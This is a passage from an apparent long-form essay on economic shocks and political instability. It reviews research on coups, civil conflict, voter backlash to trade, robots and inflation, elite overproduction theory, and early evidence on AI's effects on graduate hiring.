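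Coups follow a similar pattern. *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. One coup also made another more likely. *Thailand, Ghana and the Military "Coup Trap"* (The Globalist, 2005), an extract from a book by the economist Benjamin Friedman, covers 121 coups and similar takeovers from the 1960s to the early 1980s. Income per person fell by an average of 1.4% in the years of these takeovers and rose by 2.7% in years without a major change of government. Olson would have discounted much of this evidence because he thought most Latin American coups merely replaced one set of officers with another.

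Unrest may also shrink an economy, because investors leave when they expect a war. To separate this effect from the effect of growth on conflict, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall. Farmers irrigated only 1% of cropland in the median country of sub-Saharan Africa, so a dry year cut national income, and conflict could not cause a drought. The researchers estimated how much of each year's growth came from rainfall and compared only that part with civil conflict. In 41 countries from 1981 to 1999, a drop in growth of five percentage points raised the chance of conflict the next year by more than 12 percentage points, an increase of about half. They counted any conflict between a government and an armed group with at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

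Economists still argue about the result. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a 2011 comment with the same main title as the original paper, Antonio Ciccone objected to the use of year-to-year changes in rainfall. Rainfall tends to return to its average, so a drop may only mean that the year before was unusually wet. In *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011), Miguel and Satyanath replied that the finding also holds when they use the amount of rain instead of the change, but conceded that rain had affected growth less since 2000. The method doesn't carry over to rich countries, where a dry year barely changes national income.

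Kim (2014) used rainfall and temperature in a similar way to study coups. A drop in growth of six to eight percentage points raised the chance of a coup attempt by about 9 to 11 percentage points. Lasting oil price shocks had little effect, and Kim suggests that a lasting slump makes the government easier to overthrow but also less worth capturing. If that is right, a lasting AI boom would make the government harder to overthrow but more worth capturing.

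These results count against the claim that fast growth topples governments, which Olson's title suggests. They do less damage to his argument about the people who lose from growth, because every one of these tests uses the growth of average income, and the number of losers can rise while the average rises. Huntington's theory fares better, since he expected growth to calm rich countries and blamed most of the instability on weak institutions. The American Interest defends Olson by comparing instability to the Comet, the first passenger jet, which flew safely most of the time but crashed often enough to matter. The comparison is a fair warning about rare disasters but too generous as a defense of a theory, because it would excuse almost any theory with a few dramatic cases in its favor.

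### Growth, redistribution and reversal in an AI boom

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three kinds of change as one. The first is fast growth, meaning a rapid rise in average income. The second is a fast change in who earns what, which can happen with or without growth, as when one industry replaces another of the same size. The third is a sudden reversal, the downturn in Davies's J-curve, which can hit a whole country or only some households. The tests suggest that national growth is mostly calming and national reversals are dangerous, but they provide little evidence about fast changes in who earns what.

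If AI made output soar while wages fell, the national accounts would show a boom, and Przeworski and Limongi would count those years as safe. But families living on wages would lose income, as farmers do in a drought. Whether this would be as dangerous as a drought depends on why droughts lead to war. Miguel and colleagues think two causes work together: young men with no income are cheap to recruit, and poor governments can't afford to stop them. An AI boom of this kind would leave people with less to lose, but it would also make the government richer, provided that the government could tax the profits.

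People may also tolerate growth that doesn't benefit them, at least for a while. *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) compares them to drivers stuck in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, they cheer up because they expect to move soon. If only the other lane keeps moving, they decide that somebody is cheating and start to cross the line. In a 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas, nearly half of the respondents said that their own situation had worsened over five years, yet most thought that industry had helped people like them, usually because it had given jobs to others they knew or had heard of.

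This patience depends on people seeing others' success as a sign of their own prospects. A clerk in Rio could see a neighbor's factory job as one he might get next. A translator who watches an AI company's shares rise has no such reason for hope, and when AI replaces a colleague, she has reason to fear she may be next. Hirschman and Rothschild also describe this reaction in people who keep their jobs in a depression but start to worry when a neighbor loses his. The period of tolerance could therefore be short in an AI boom, or never start, unless people saw some of the gains early.

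No past case combines all of this, though Britain's industrial revolution probably comes closest. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only about 12%. But this took sixty years, wages stagnated more than they fell, and most British men couldn't vote. In South Korea and Taiwan, wages rose with output. Iran's boom needed few workers because oil provided so much of the money, but the oil industry had not taken over jobs that Iranians already did. Iran was also much poorer than the United States is now, and its economy was slowing before the revolution. If AI investment collapsed after wages had already fallen, the United States would also have a national economic reversal, the kind of shock that the tests link to falling governments, though only in poorer countries.

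AI could also weaken Olson's case for exempting the United States. He trusted institutions that had adapted to industrial change over generations, but AI could bring comparable change within a few years. Still, Americans whose wages fell could vote the government out in regular elections, which Iranians could not do in 1978.

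## How voters punish economic shocks: trade, robots and inflation

Voters in rich democracies can remove a government over lost jobs or high prices, so much of the economic backlash there appears in election results. Economists have closely studied how voters responded to Chinese imports, industrial robots and the inflation of 2021 to 2023. Some people lost their jobs to imports and robots, mostly in particular regions, while inflation affected nearly everyone. Both kinds of evidence are relevant to AI, which could threaten jobs as robots did and may also raise some prices, such as the price of electricity.

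### How researchers measure exposure

Asking people how badly a shock hurt them is unreliable, because those who already dislike the government tend to say the economy is bad. Researchers instead calculate exposure, a measure of how strongly a shock hits a region or a worker. For a region, they take the share of workers that each industry employed before the shock, multiply it by the national shock to that industry, and add up the results:

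exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × national shock to the industry).

In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) define the shock to an industry as the growth in imports from China, as a percentage of what Americans had earlier bought from that industry. A town's exposure is the sum of these shocks, each weighted by the industry's share of the town's workers. Suppose two towns each have 20% of their workers in factories. In the first, 15% make furniture and 5% process food, and in the second, 5% make furniture and 15% process food. Chinese imports grow by 10% of the American market for furniture and by 1% of the market for food. The furniture town's exposure is 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.55 percentage points, and the food town's is 0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.65. Because both towns have the same share of factory workers, a later difference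 in their voting is less likely to come from a general decline of factory towns.

Imports can also rise for reasons mostly unrelated to China. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture, so furniture imports rise while American furniture workers are doing well, which makes the imports look less harmful than they are. Autor and colleagues address this as Miguel and colleagues did with rainfall, by using only the part of import growth predicted by an outside measure, called an instrument. Their instrument is Chinese imports into eight other rich countries, including Australia, Germany and Japan. If China sells more furniture in all of them, Chinese factories have probably become cheaper or better. Robot studies use robot installations abroad in the same way. The method would fail if demand for the same goods boomed in every rich country at once.

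### Chinese imports

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. Autor and colleagues compared American counties at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports (more exposed than three-quarters of counties) with those at the 25th. Between the 2000 and 2016 presidential elections, the more exposed counties moved about one percentage point further toward the Republican candidate. This estimate and a similar one for 2000 to 2008 both just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the example above, the furniture town would have moved about 1.5 points further than the food town.

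The effects on Congress were larger. Between 2002 and 2010, the same difference in exposure raised the chance that a district would elect a conservative Republican by about 15 percentage points, although imports barely changed the Republican share of the congressional vote. Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, while Democrats gained them in safe ones. Moderate Democrats lost the most. In counties where most residents were non-white or Hispanic, exposure instead helped liberal Democrats, again mainly at the expense of moderate ones. Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong but not definitive, and warn that splitting the data by race makes false positives more likely.

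Another team, led by the economist Yi Che, found that imports from China helped Democrats. Autor and colleagues reply that Che's team studied earlier presidential elections, from 1992 to 2008, and mixed races with and without an incumbent president. If both teams are right, voters exposed to Chinese imports first turned to the party more skeptical of trade and later to the one more hostile to the establishment. The direction of a backlash would then depend on what the parties offer at the time.

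In Western Europe, competition from Chinese imports helped nationalist parties. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2017) studied 76 elections in fifteen countries between 1988 and 2007, using Chinese imports into the United States as their instrument. They focused particularly on the radical right, meaning nationalist parties to the right of ordinary conservatives, such as France's National Front. Chinese imports per worker grew by about 50 euros more over two years in a region at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. This difference added about 0.7 percentage points to the radical-right vote, which averaged 5%. Service and public-sector workers reacted about as strongly as others, although they didn't make anything that competed with Chinese goods.

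Colantone and Stanig (2016), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, applied the method to the British referendum on leaving the European Union. An increase of one standard deviation in a region's exposure was associated with a Leave vote about two percentage points higher. Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%. Here too, service workers in exposed regions reacted much like factory workers, and retired people were the main exception. Voters seem to have considered their region's economy as well as their own situation. Service workers also had some personal stake, because local businesses such as cafés lose customers when a factory closes.

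### Robots

A region's exposure to robots is its mix of industries multiplied by the number of robots each industry installed per worker. This misses what happens to individuals. If a man loses his job at a car plant and becomes a janitor in a fast-food restaurant, a measure based on his current occupation would count him as safe, because robots hardly threaten that job. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) avoids this by estimating what each person would probably have done in the labor market of the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region. It multiplies the person's chance of being in each occupation by how easily machines could do that work, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the growth of robots in the country. The janitor then counts as exposed because men like him often worked in car plants in the early 1990s.

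Across fourteen countries, Anelli and two colleagues found that people more exposed to robot adoption were more likely to vote for the radical right. According to their university, Bocconi, the published study found a difference of 3.5 percentage points between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure, when average support for those parties was around 5%. In northern France in 2002, where the gaps in exposure were unusually wide, the most and least exposed people differed by up to 6.5 points. Exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy, which is closer to a loss of what Easton called diffuse support than to disapproval of one government. One weakness is that the exposure measure combines age, sex and education, which affect how people vote anyway. The 2019 version did not control for them separately because exposure was calculated from them.

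The average region in the 2019 study added only 7.6 robots a year for every 100,000 workers. Anelli and colleagues cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that each robot in an American commuting zone eliminated about six jobs. At that rate the average region would lose about 46 jobs per 100,000 workers a year, far too few for the people who lost them to have moved the vote by several points. If the electoral estimates are right, robots must have changed votes mostly among people who couldn't get the jobs their fathers had or who feared losing their own.

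The economists Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Donald Trump gained more over Mitt Romney's 2012 vote in places where exposure to robots had grown more. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and become president if exposure had not increased in the years just before the 2016 election. Autor and colleagues calculated that she would also have won all three states if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Trump won the three by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so almost anything that moved a few voters could have decided the election. Autor and colleagues add that their calculation assumes imports affected the election only through local votes in 2016, though imports had already changed who sat in Congress.

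### Decline without job loss, and the winners

The political scientist Thomas Kurer used German, Swiss and British household surveys to follow routine workers, such as machine operators and clerks, over many years as their occupations shrank. Most routine workers aren't fired when this happens; employers just hire fewer new ones as the old ones retire. In a 2020 paper, Kurer found that workers who stayed in routine jobs were drawn to conservative and especially right-wing populist parties. They too were responding to relative deprivation, a sense that their standing was slipping compared with other people's, rather than to poverty.

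According to a summary by the British Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a study of eleven countries by Zhen Jie Im and colleagues also found that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to vote for the radical right, which drew these votes largely from mainstream conservatives. Radical right parties were winning over people who thought they might fall in social standing.

Technology also creates winners, and their gains can affect how they vote. Aina Gallego, Kurer and Nikolas Schöll studied British workers as their industries bought more computers and software. Educated workers in these industries gained, and became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour. The Conservatives governed for only part of the period, so loyalty to the party in office doesn't fully explain the shift. The study also found some evidence that the losers moved toward the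 UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the EU, but Anelli and colleagues note that there was too little data for a firm conclusion. Winners are easy to overlook because they don't protest. If AI raises the incomes of many office workers while it ruins some, the winners could sustain support for mainstream parties for a while.

### Why the losers turned right

People at risk from automation tell pollsters that they want the government to do more about inequality, which ought to help the left. Anelli and colleagues found that it didn't, and that mainstream left parties may even have lost votes. They suggest that promises of redistribution had stopped sounding credible, partly because governments were short of money after the financial crisis, and that center-left parties had moved so close to the center-right on welfare that workers saw little to choose between. This resembles Acemoglu's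 argument about promises made to people who can't enforce them. (Whether generous welfare spending softens the backlash is a separate dispute.)

Unions may also have mattered, because they used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig said he suspected their decline was partly why the reaction was right-wing. Regions that adopted more robots lost union members, mostly because jobs moved into industries with fewer unions.

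Misplaced blame probably helped the right as well. Anelli and colleagues describe research in which people favored tariffs as the answer to layoffs even when technology had caused them. In one experiment, participants choosing whom a company should dismiss picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was an unspecified restructuring. Automation is hard to vote against, and nationalist parties offered voters other targets to blame. Voters who blame AI companies by name may not look for other targets.

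### How much economic shocks explain

The political scientist Yotam Margalit argued in 2019 that economists had overstated the role of economic insecurity in populism. He distinguished between factors that can decide an election and factors that explain a movement's support. Leave would have lost the Brexit referendum with two points less, so a moderate difference in exposure to imports could have changed the result. But that difference would explain only about two of Leave's 52 points. Similarly, multiplying Colantone and Stanig's European estimate by the average import shock, instead of by the gap between regions, suggests that imports account for about one point of the radical right's average vote share of five percent.

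One reply is that these studies compare regions, so they can't detect an effect that all regions share. If the China shock made people all over Britain distrust free trade, comparing British regions wouldn't reveal it. This is a fair point, but it shows only that the total effect could be larger. Anelli and colleagues told PsyPost that they had documented one process in an "inherently multi-causal phenomenon."

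Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, the best-known advocates of a cultural explanation, argued in *Cultural Backlash* (2019) that older, less educated and more religious people turned to populists because their values had gone from the norm to a minority view within one lifetime. In their account, attitudes to immigration, authority and sexual morality predict populist voting more consistently than income or unemployment does. Diana Mutz, who surveyed the same Americans in 2012 and 2016, found that a decline in people's own finances did not predict a switch to Trump, whereas a feeling that their group was losing its dominant status did. (Other researchers who reanalyzed her data thought that economic interests mattered more than she allowed.)

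Once Colantone and Stanig controlled for attitudes to immigration, the import shock explained little more of the Brexit vote. This supports the cultural view less than it first seems to, because those attitudes were more hostile where imports had hit harder and had no clear link to how many immigrants lived nearby. In the published version of *Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018), neither the overall number of immigrants in a region nor the recent inflow predicted more votes for Leave, although immigration from the countries that had recently joined the EU did. If losing factories made people hostile to immigrants, and that hostility made them vote Leave, then controlling for hostility removes part of the effect of imports.

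*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that the effect of robots survived controls for nativism, traditional values, globalization and perceived threats to status. The American results suggest that the economic and cultural explanations depend on each other, since the same imports pushed mostly white areas to the right and other areas to the left. *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe* (Colantone and Stanig, 2019) also treats the two explanations as partly rivals and partly complements. Economic decline seems to make people look for a new party, and their identity and the available parties influence which one they choose. Values changed across whole countries, so a purely cultural account has trouble explaining why they produced more nationalism in former textile towns.

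Estimates based on the exposure formula also face two technical problems. Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues showed in 2020 that the formula can mislead if places with certain industries were already changing for other reasons. Furniture towns, for example, were often in the South, where white voters had been moving to the Republicans for decades. Autor and colleagues adjust for region, race, education and earlier votes. These controls cut their estimate for 2000 to 2016 by more than half, which suggests that the worry was justified, but they don't eliminate the effect. Rodrigo Adão and colleagues found in 2019 that the usual margins of error can be far too narrow, because distant towns with the same industries rise and fall together. When they assigned made-up random shocks to American industries, standard tests gave a significant result up to 55% of the time, instead of the expected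 5%. Wider margins would matter most for the presidential results, which are barely significant already. The case for an effect therefore depends more on similar findings from several countries and shocks than on any single estimate.

### Inflation and the elections of 2024

After decades of fairly stable prices in most rich countries, inflation came back in 2021 as the pandemic disrupted supplies and governments spent heavily to support incomes. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then drove up the cost of energy and food. Annual inflation peaked at 9.1% in the United States in June 2022 and at 11.1% in Britain that October. By late 2024 American inflation was below 3%, but prices were still about 20% higher than in January 2021.

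Governing parties did badly in 2024 whatever their politics. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* found that the governing party lost vote share in each of ten major developed countries that held national elections that year, the first time this had happened in almost 120 years of records. Britain's Conservatives fell from 44% of the vote to 24%, and the Democrats lost the White House. In poorer countries, India's governing party lost its majority and had to rely on allies, and South Africa's African National Congress lost its majority for the first time since apartheid ended. Inflation was only part of the reason. The Conservatives had been in office for fourteen years under five prime ministers, and South Africa had long had mass unemployment and power cuts.

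Jonathan Federle, Cathrin Mohr and Moritz Schularick studied inflation surprises and 365 elections in 18 advanced economies since 1948. They defined a surprise as the difference between actual inflation and the rate people would have expected from forecasts or past experience. A surprise of ten percentage points raised the vote share of extremist, anti-system and populist parties by about 15%, so parties with a combined 10% of the vote would get about 11.5%. Such parties make similar gains after a financial crisis. The effect was larger when real wages, meaning wages adjusted for inflation, had fallen than when they had held up.

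*Why Do We Dislike Inflation?*, a 2024 study by the economist Stefanie Stantcheva, surveyed Americans and found that their main complaint was that prices rise faster than pay. But people who had received a raise during the inflation credited it to their own performance or to changing jobs, and seldom saw it as compensation for higher prices. A worker whose pay had kept up could therefore still resent higher prices. This helps explain the 2024 US election result, which came even though average hourly pay had risen slightly more than prices since just before the pandemic.

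### Disruption or purchasing power

American unemployment was only about 4% at the 2024 election and layoffs were low, so job losses can't explain why voters turned against the government. A recession that raises unemployment from 4% to 8% puts one worker in 25 out of a job, while an 8% rise in prices affects everyone who shops. Japan is an even clearer case, with unemployment of about 2.5%. Its inflation was mild by foreign standards, but by May 2024 real wages had fallen for 26 straight months. The Liberal Democratic Party lost its majority in the lower house that October, though a scandal over hidden political funds also hurt it.

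Mexico had inflation too, peaking at almost 9% in 2022, but the governing party's candidate, Claudia Sheinbaum, won the 2024 presidential election with about 60% of the vote, more than her popular predecessor had won in 2018. Between the two elections, the government had roughly doubled the minimum wage after inflation and expanded cash payments to the elderly. Her victory is more consistent with voters punishing governments when their pay buys less than with voters punishing rising prices as such.

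Incumbents also won in Canada and Australia in the spring of 2025, after inflation had come down, partly because of Donald Trump. Canada's Liberals had trailed by more than 20 points in January. Trump had been threatening the country with tariffs and annexation since late 2024, and he imposed the first tariffs in March, the same month the Liberals replaced Justin Trudeau with Mark Carney. In Australia, Labor increased its majority while comparisons with Trump hurt the opposition. Tariffs are an economic shock, but in Canada they helped the party in power because voters blamed a foreign president and wanted someone to stand up to him.

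These cases suggest that a government is more likely to lose an election over a loss of purchasing power than over economic disruption, provided that voters blame it for the loss. Inflation can bring down a party of the left or right within a couple of years. Losing an industry has slower effects, but it can change which parties a region votes for, and the regions that imports hit were still voting differently years later. Disruption can also shift votes without a loss of income, which Kurer's routine workers hadn't necessarily suffered.

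This makes AI's effect on prices politically important. If AI cut the cost of legal advice, tutoring and software, people whose wages held steady could buy more. Stantcheva's results suggest they might not thank the government or the AI companies, since people took credit for their raises and blamed others for rising prices. Cheaper tutoring would also do little for someone whose wages had fallen and who spent most of their income on rent and food.

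### Early evidence on AI and voting

Methods that compare regions may work poorly for AI. Autor and colleagues point out that imports hit a limited number of factory towns very hard, whereas technological change has affected both those towns and rich cities full of professionals. AI can do much of the work of office staff, who live almost everywhere. If every region had the same share of exposed workers, comparing regions would show no effect even if AI had reduced support for the government by five points nationwide. For now, surveys of individuals provide better evidence.

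Fear of automation does not necessarily change people's political views. In three experiments published in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the present and future effects of automation on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

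*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), the most detailed recent survey, covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Julian Jacobs works at Oxford University and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. He sorted workers by what they valued most in their jobs. A third most valued the work itself, roughly a quarter pay and benefits, slightly fewer the company of others, and 17% status. He then asked how likely they thought AI was to replace them within ten years.

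Workers who expected AI to take their own jobs were no more likely than other workers to say they would vote for a right-wing or populist party, whatever they valued about work. They also had a somewhat better opinion of AI's effect on their country's politics. Many seem not to have seen replacement as a disaster. Among status-driven workers who expected AI to replace them, 54% thought it would be good for job availability in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay.

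Workers who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry took a much more negative view of its political effects, and the link was strongest among those who valued their work for more than the pay. In Britain they were also more likely to think that the political and economic system was rigged. This fits the older finding that people take collective action more readily when they feel their group has been wronged than when they are personally disappointed. But Jacobs measured attitudes at one moment, and warns that he can't tell which causes which. Someone who already thinks the system is rigged may expect the worst from AI. The questions about AI's effects on jobs and on politics also used similar scales, so people who are gloomy about everything probably account for some of the link.

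Jacobs found no populist vote, but this is weaker evidence about the future than it looks. Imports and robots had been changing towns for years before economists found their effects in elections, whereas in mid-2026 most of the workers who expected AI to replace them still had their jobs. No populist party in the four countries had made AI its main issue either. The November midterms in the United States can't settle whether AI will produce a populist vote, because most voters ranked the cost of living well above AI.

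AI has had a clearer effect on votes through household bills than through jobs. In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two Republicans with Democrats on the state commission that regulates electricity rates, after a campaign dominated by rising power bills in which data centers were a prominent issue. People could vote against the incumbents for approving the rates even if they had no fear for their jobs and no opinion of chatbots.

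## Displaced professionals and the theory of elite overproduction

Imports and robots mainly threatened factory workers, but AI can also do much of the work of programmers, lawyers and analysts. The sociologist Jack Goldstone and the ecologist-turned-historian Peter Turchin think such people endanger a government more than poor workers do when too many compete for too few good positions. Turchin calls this surplus elite overproduction. In their theory, it leads to revolts and civil wars when it coincides with popular distress and a weak state.

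### The political stress index

Goldstone set out the theory in a 1991 book on early modern revolutions and rebellions. He and Turchin compare revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds up slowly enough for researchers to measure it, while the trigger, such as a killing by the police, is close to unpredictable. Their political stress index measures only the pressure:

political stress = popular distress × elite competition × state weakness.

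Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, define the three factors for the United States using gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces:

popular distress = (GDP per person ÷ workers' wage) × share of people living in cities × share of people in their twenties

elite competition = (GDP per person ÷ average elite income) × (members of the elite ÷ government jobs)

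state weakness = (national debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government.

Popular distress is measured by comparing wages with the whole economy, so it rises when the economy grows faster than wages, even if nobody's pay falls. The elite competition factor is very sensitive to the size of the elite. If the elite doubles while profits and government jobs stay the same, average elite income halves and the number of rivals for each post doubles, so the factor quadruples.

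Goldstone multiplied the factors because he thought each pressure made the others worse. Frustrated elites can recruit angry workers, and a bankrupt state can't buy off either group. Suppose all three factors equal 1 in a calm country. If elite competition doubles, political stress rises from 1 to 2. In a country where popular distress and state weakness are both 3, the same doubling raises stress from 9 to 18, an increase nine times as large. If the index added the factors instead, the doubling would add 1 in both countries.

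Multiplying also means that one very low factor makes the whole index low. Taken literally, the index implies that a country without debt is safe, however miserable its people are. Romania had just paid off its foreign debt when a revolution overthrew its government in December 1989.

The index gives no clear forecast for an AI boom. If AI doubled GDP while wages, debt and trust stayed the same, popular distress would double and state weakness would halve, so the two would cancel out. Elite competition would ease at first because the elite would have more profits to share. In Turchin's model, those profits then lift more people into the elite, and competition returns. He calculated the size of the American elite from wages in this way, not by counting graduates, so the formula leaves out unemployed law graduates, who are the kind of people the theory is about.

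### Failed examination candidates in China

Poor people greatly outnumber the elite but seldom have the money or contacts to organize beyond their own district. People who trained for elite positions but failed to get them can write, raise funds and run an organization, and they know others in the same situation. They also grew up expecting a good career, so their relative deprivation is greater than that of someone who never hoped for one. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro had all trained as lawyers, but so had Alexander Kerensky, whose government Lenin overthrew. Educated people lead most political movements, including those that defend the existing order.

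China's last dynasty, the Qing, is a favorite case of the theory's supporters. *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), which Turchin co-wrote, describes how the government chose most senior officials through a series of examinations. The population grew from 125 million in 1700 to over 400 million in 1850, while the number of senior posts barely changed. In 1691, 2,500 candidates took the metropolitan examination, one of the last steps toward high office, and 6.2% passed. In 1850, there were 6,000 candidates and 3.5% passed. Short of money, the government also sold more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850, so richer men could buy degrees that others had studied for years to earn.

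Hong Xiuquan, a village schoolteacher, failed the civil service examinations four times. After one failure he fell ill and had visions, and he later concluded that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers in southern China were mostly poor farmers, miners and charcoal burners, but Orlandi and colleagues note that almost all the top leaders of his movement had failed the examinations repeatedly. They rebelled in 1850, captured Nanjing in 1853 and made it their capital. They held their own examinations there, based on Hong's religious teachings. More than 20 million people died before the government crushed the Taiping Rebellion in 1864.

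The case fits the theory well, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it seems. Hong failed at the lowest level, so pass rates in the metropolitan examination don't measure his chances. Orlandi and colleagues found that the index accounted for about half of the variation in internal wars over 28 decades and predicted them better than droughts, famines or foreign wars did. For China, however, they measured popular distress by the number of people per unit of farmland and elite competition by the number of people per top degree. Population growth raises both measures, so it is hard to separate the effects of competition for degrees from those of scarce farmland. Rebellions also weakened the state, since the Qing spent more than 290 million taels of silver suppressing the Taiping alone.

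A better test of the theory came in 1905, when China's government abolished the civil service examinations. Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia reported in 2016 that districts which had had more examination places per person were more likely to produce revolutionaries afterward and to rise up in 1911. This is probably the closest historical parallel to AI closing off entry to a profession, though AI has not yet done that, let alone as suddenly as the abolition did.

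### The forecast for 2020

In 2010 Turchin wrote in *Nature* that the next decade would probably bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. Few people expected this, because riots had been declining for decades. Turchin and Korotayev later counted riots and anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people, and found that both had increased about tenfold in the United States after 2010. Their data ended in 2018, and they finished the analysis in January 2020, before the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in summer 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. They judged the forecast accurate, and it correctly predicted that instability would rise when many commentators had the direction wrong.

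It is less clear that Turchin was right for the reasons he gave. In the United States, peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. Peaceful marches are ordinary democratic politics and don't show that people have stopped accepting the rules. Turchin and Korotayev counted demonstrations and riots because revolutions and major government crises are too rare in rich democracies to reveal a trend. They also found similar increases in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had built a full model. The theory may apply there too, or something all these countries shared, such as the financial crisis or smartphones, may have caused the increases. Turchin had not said how large an increase would count as success, and unrest in 2010 was so low that it had little room to fall.

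Flexible definitions make the theory harder to refute. Popular distress is defined as low wages in America and scarce farmland in China. Each choice is sensible, but a researcher who can choose after the fact is more likely to find a match. The theory has also had few independent tests. Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty historical crises but concede that the earliest tests were partly circular, because Goldstone had used the same data to build the theory. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the mathematical approach to history that Turchin founded, covers 35 works centered on the theory. Only two of them set out to test it, and one of those is Turchin and Korotayev's own assessment.

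### AI and graduates' first jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is blocking careers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by three Stanford economists that was first published in August 2025 and has since been extended to June 2026. The economists used payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and divided them into fifths. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employers had cut hiring rather than fired more people.

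Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these figures early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that the market for graduates worsened for other reasons, or that AI mostly affects the kind of work graduates do.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. It studies 5,414 large firms that already stored their code on GitHub, a platform owned by Microsoft, where Dillon works. Firms found it easier to buy GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, when their contracts came up for review, and the review dates were set before Copilot existed. Comparing firms with earlier and later reviews therefore works much like an experiment. Among firms that adopted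 Copilot because of a review, hiring of technical workers fell by 29% after a year, and hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. Layoffs did not increase, and hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff did not change. The data end in June 2025, before more capable coding agents spread through large companies.

Studies of broader groups find much smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records. They ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than in others. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared unemployment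 among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work, with earlier summers. It had not risen significantly, even counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

Graduates' troubles also began before ChatGPT. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, dates this reversal to early 2019. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, attributes 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. The rise was small. Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in 2017–2019 and 3.7% in 2022–2025, according to CBS News, so remote work would explain about 0.4 percentage points. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* instead blames reduced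 hiring in nearly every industry.

*College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports, using New York Fed figures, that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 stood at 5.2% between July and September 2026, the lowest rate for over a year. Of those with jobs, 42.5% were underemployed, meaning they worked in occupations that usually don't require a degree.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café counts as employed, so AI could keep graduates out of a profession without raising unemployment much. There is good evidence that AI has reduced hiring of junior programmers, but no comparable evidence yet for graduates as a whole. Many graduates who can't find work blame AI, whether or not economists agree, and that belief may matter as much politically as AI's actual effect on hiring. Irene Chang, who graduated in engineering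 from Georgia Tech in May, told NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that she had sent about 450 applications and had no offers.

### Protest, exit or protection

Losing work often makes people withdraw from politics. In the early 1930s, researchers studied the Austrian village of Marienthal after its textile mill had closed and found that residents were resigned rather than rebellious. They even borrowed fewer library books, although they had far more time to read. But they were mill workers, and graduates tend to be more active in politics.

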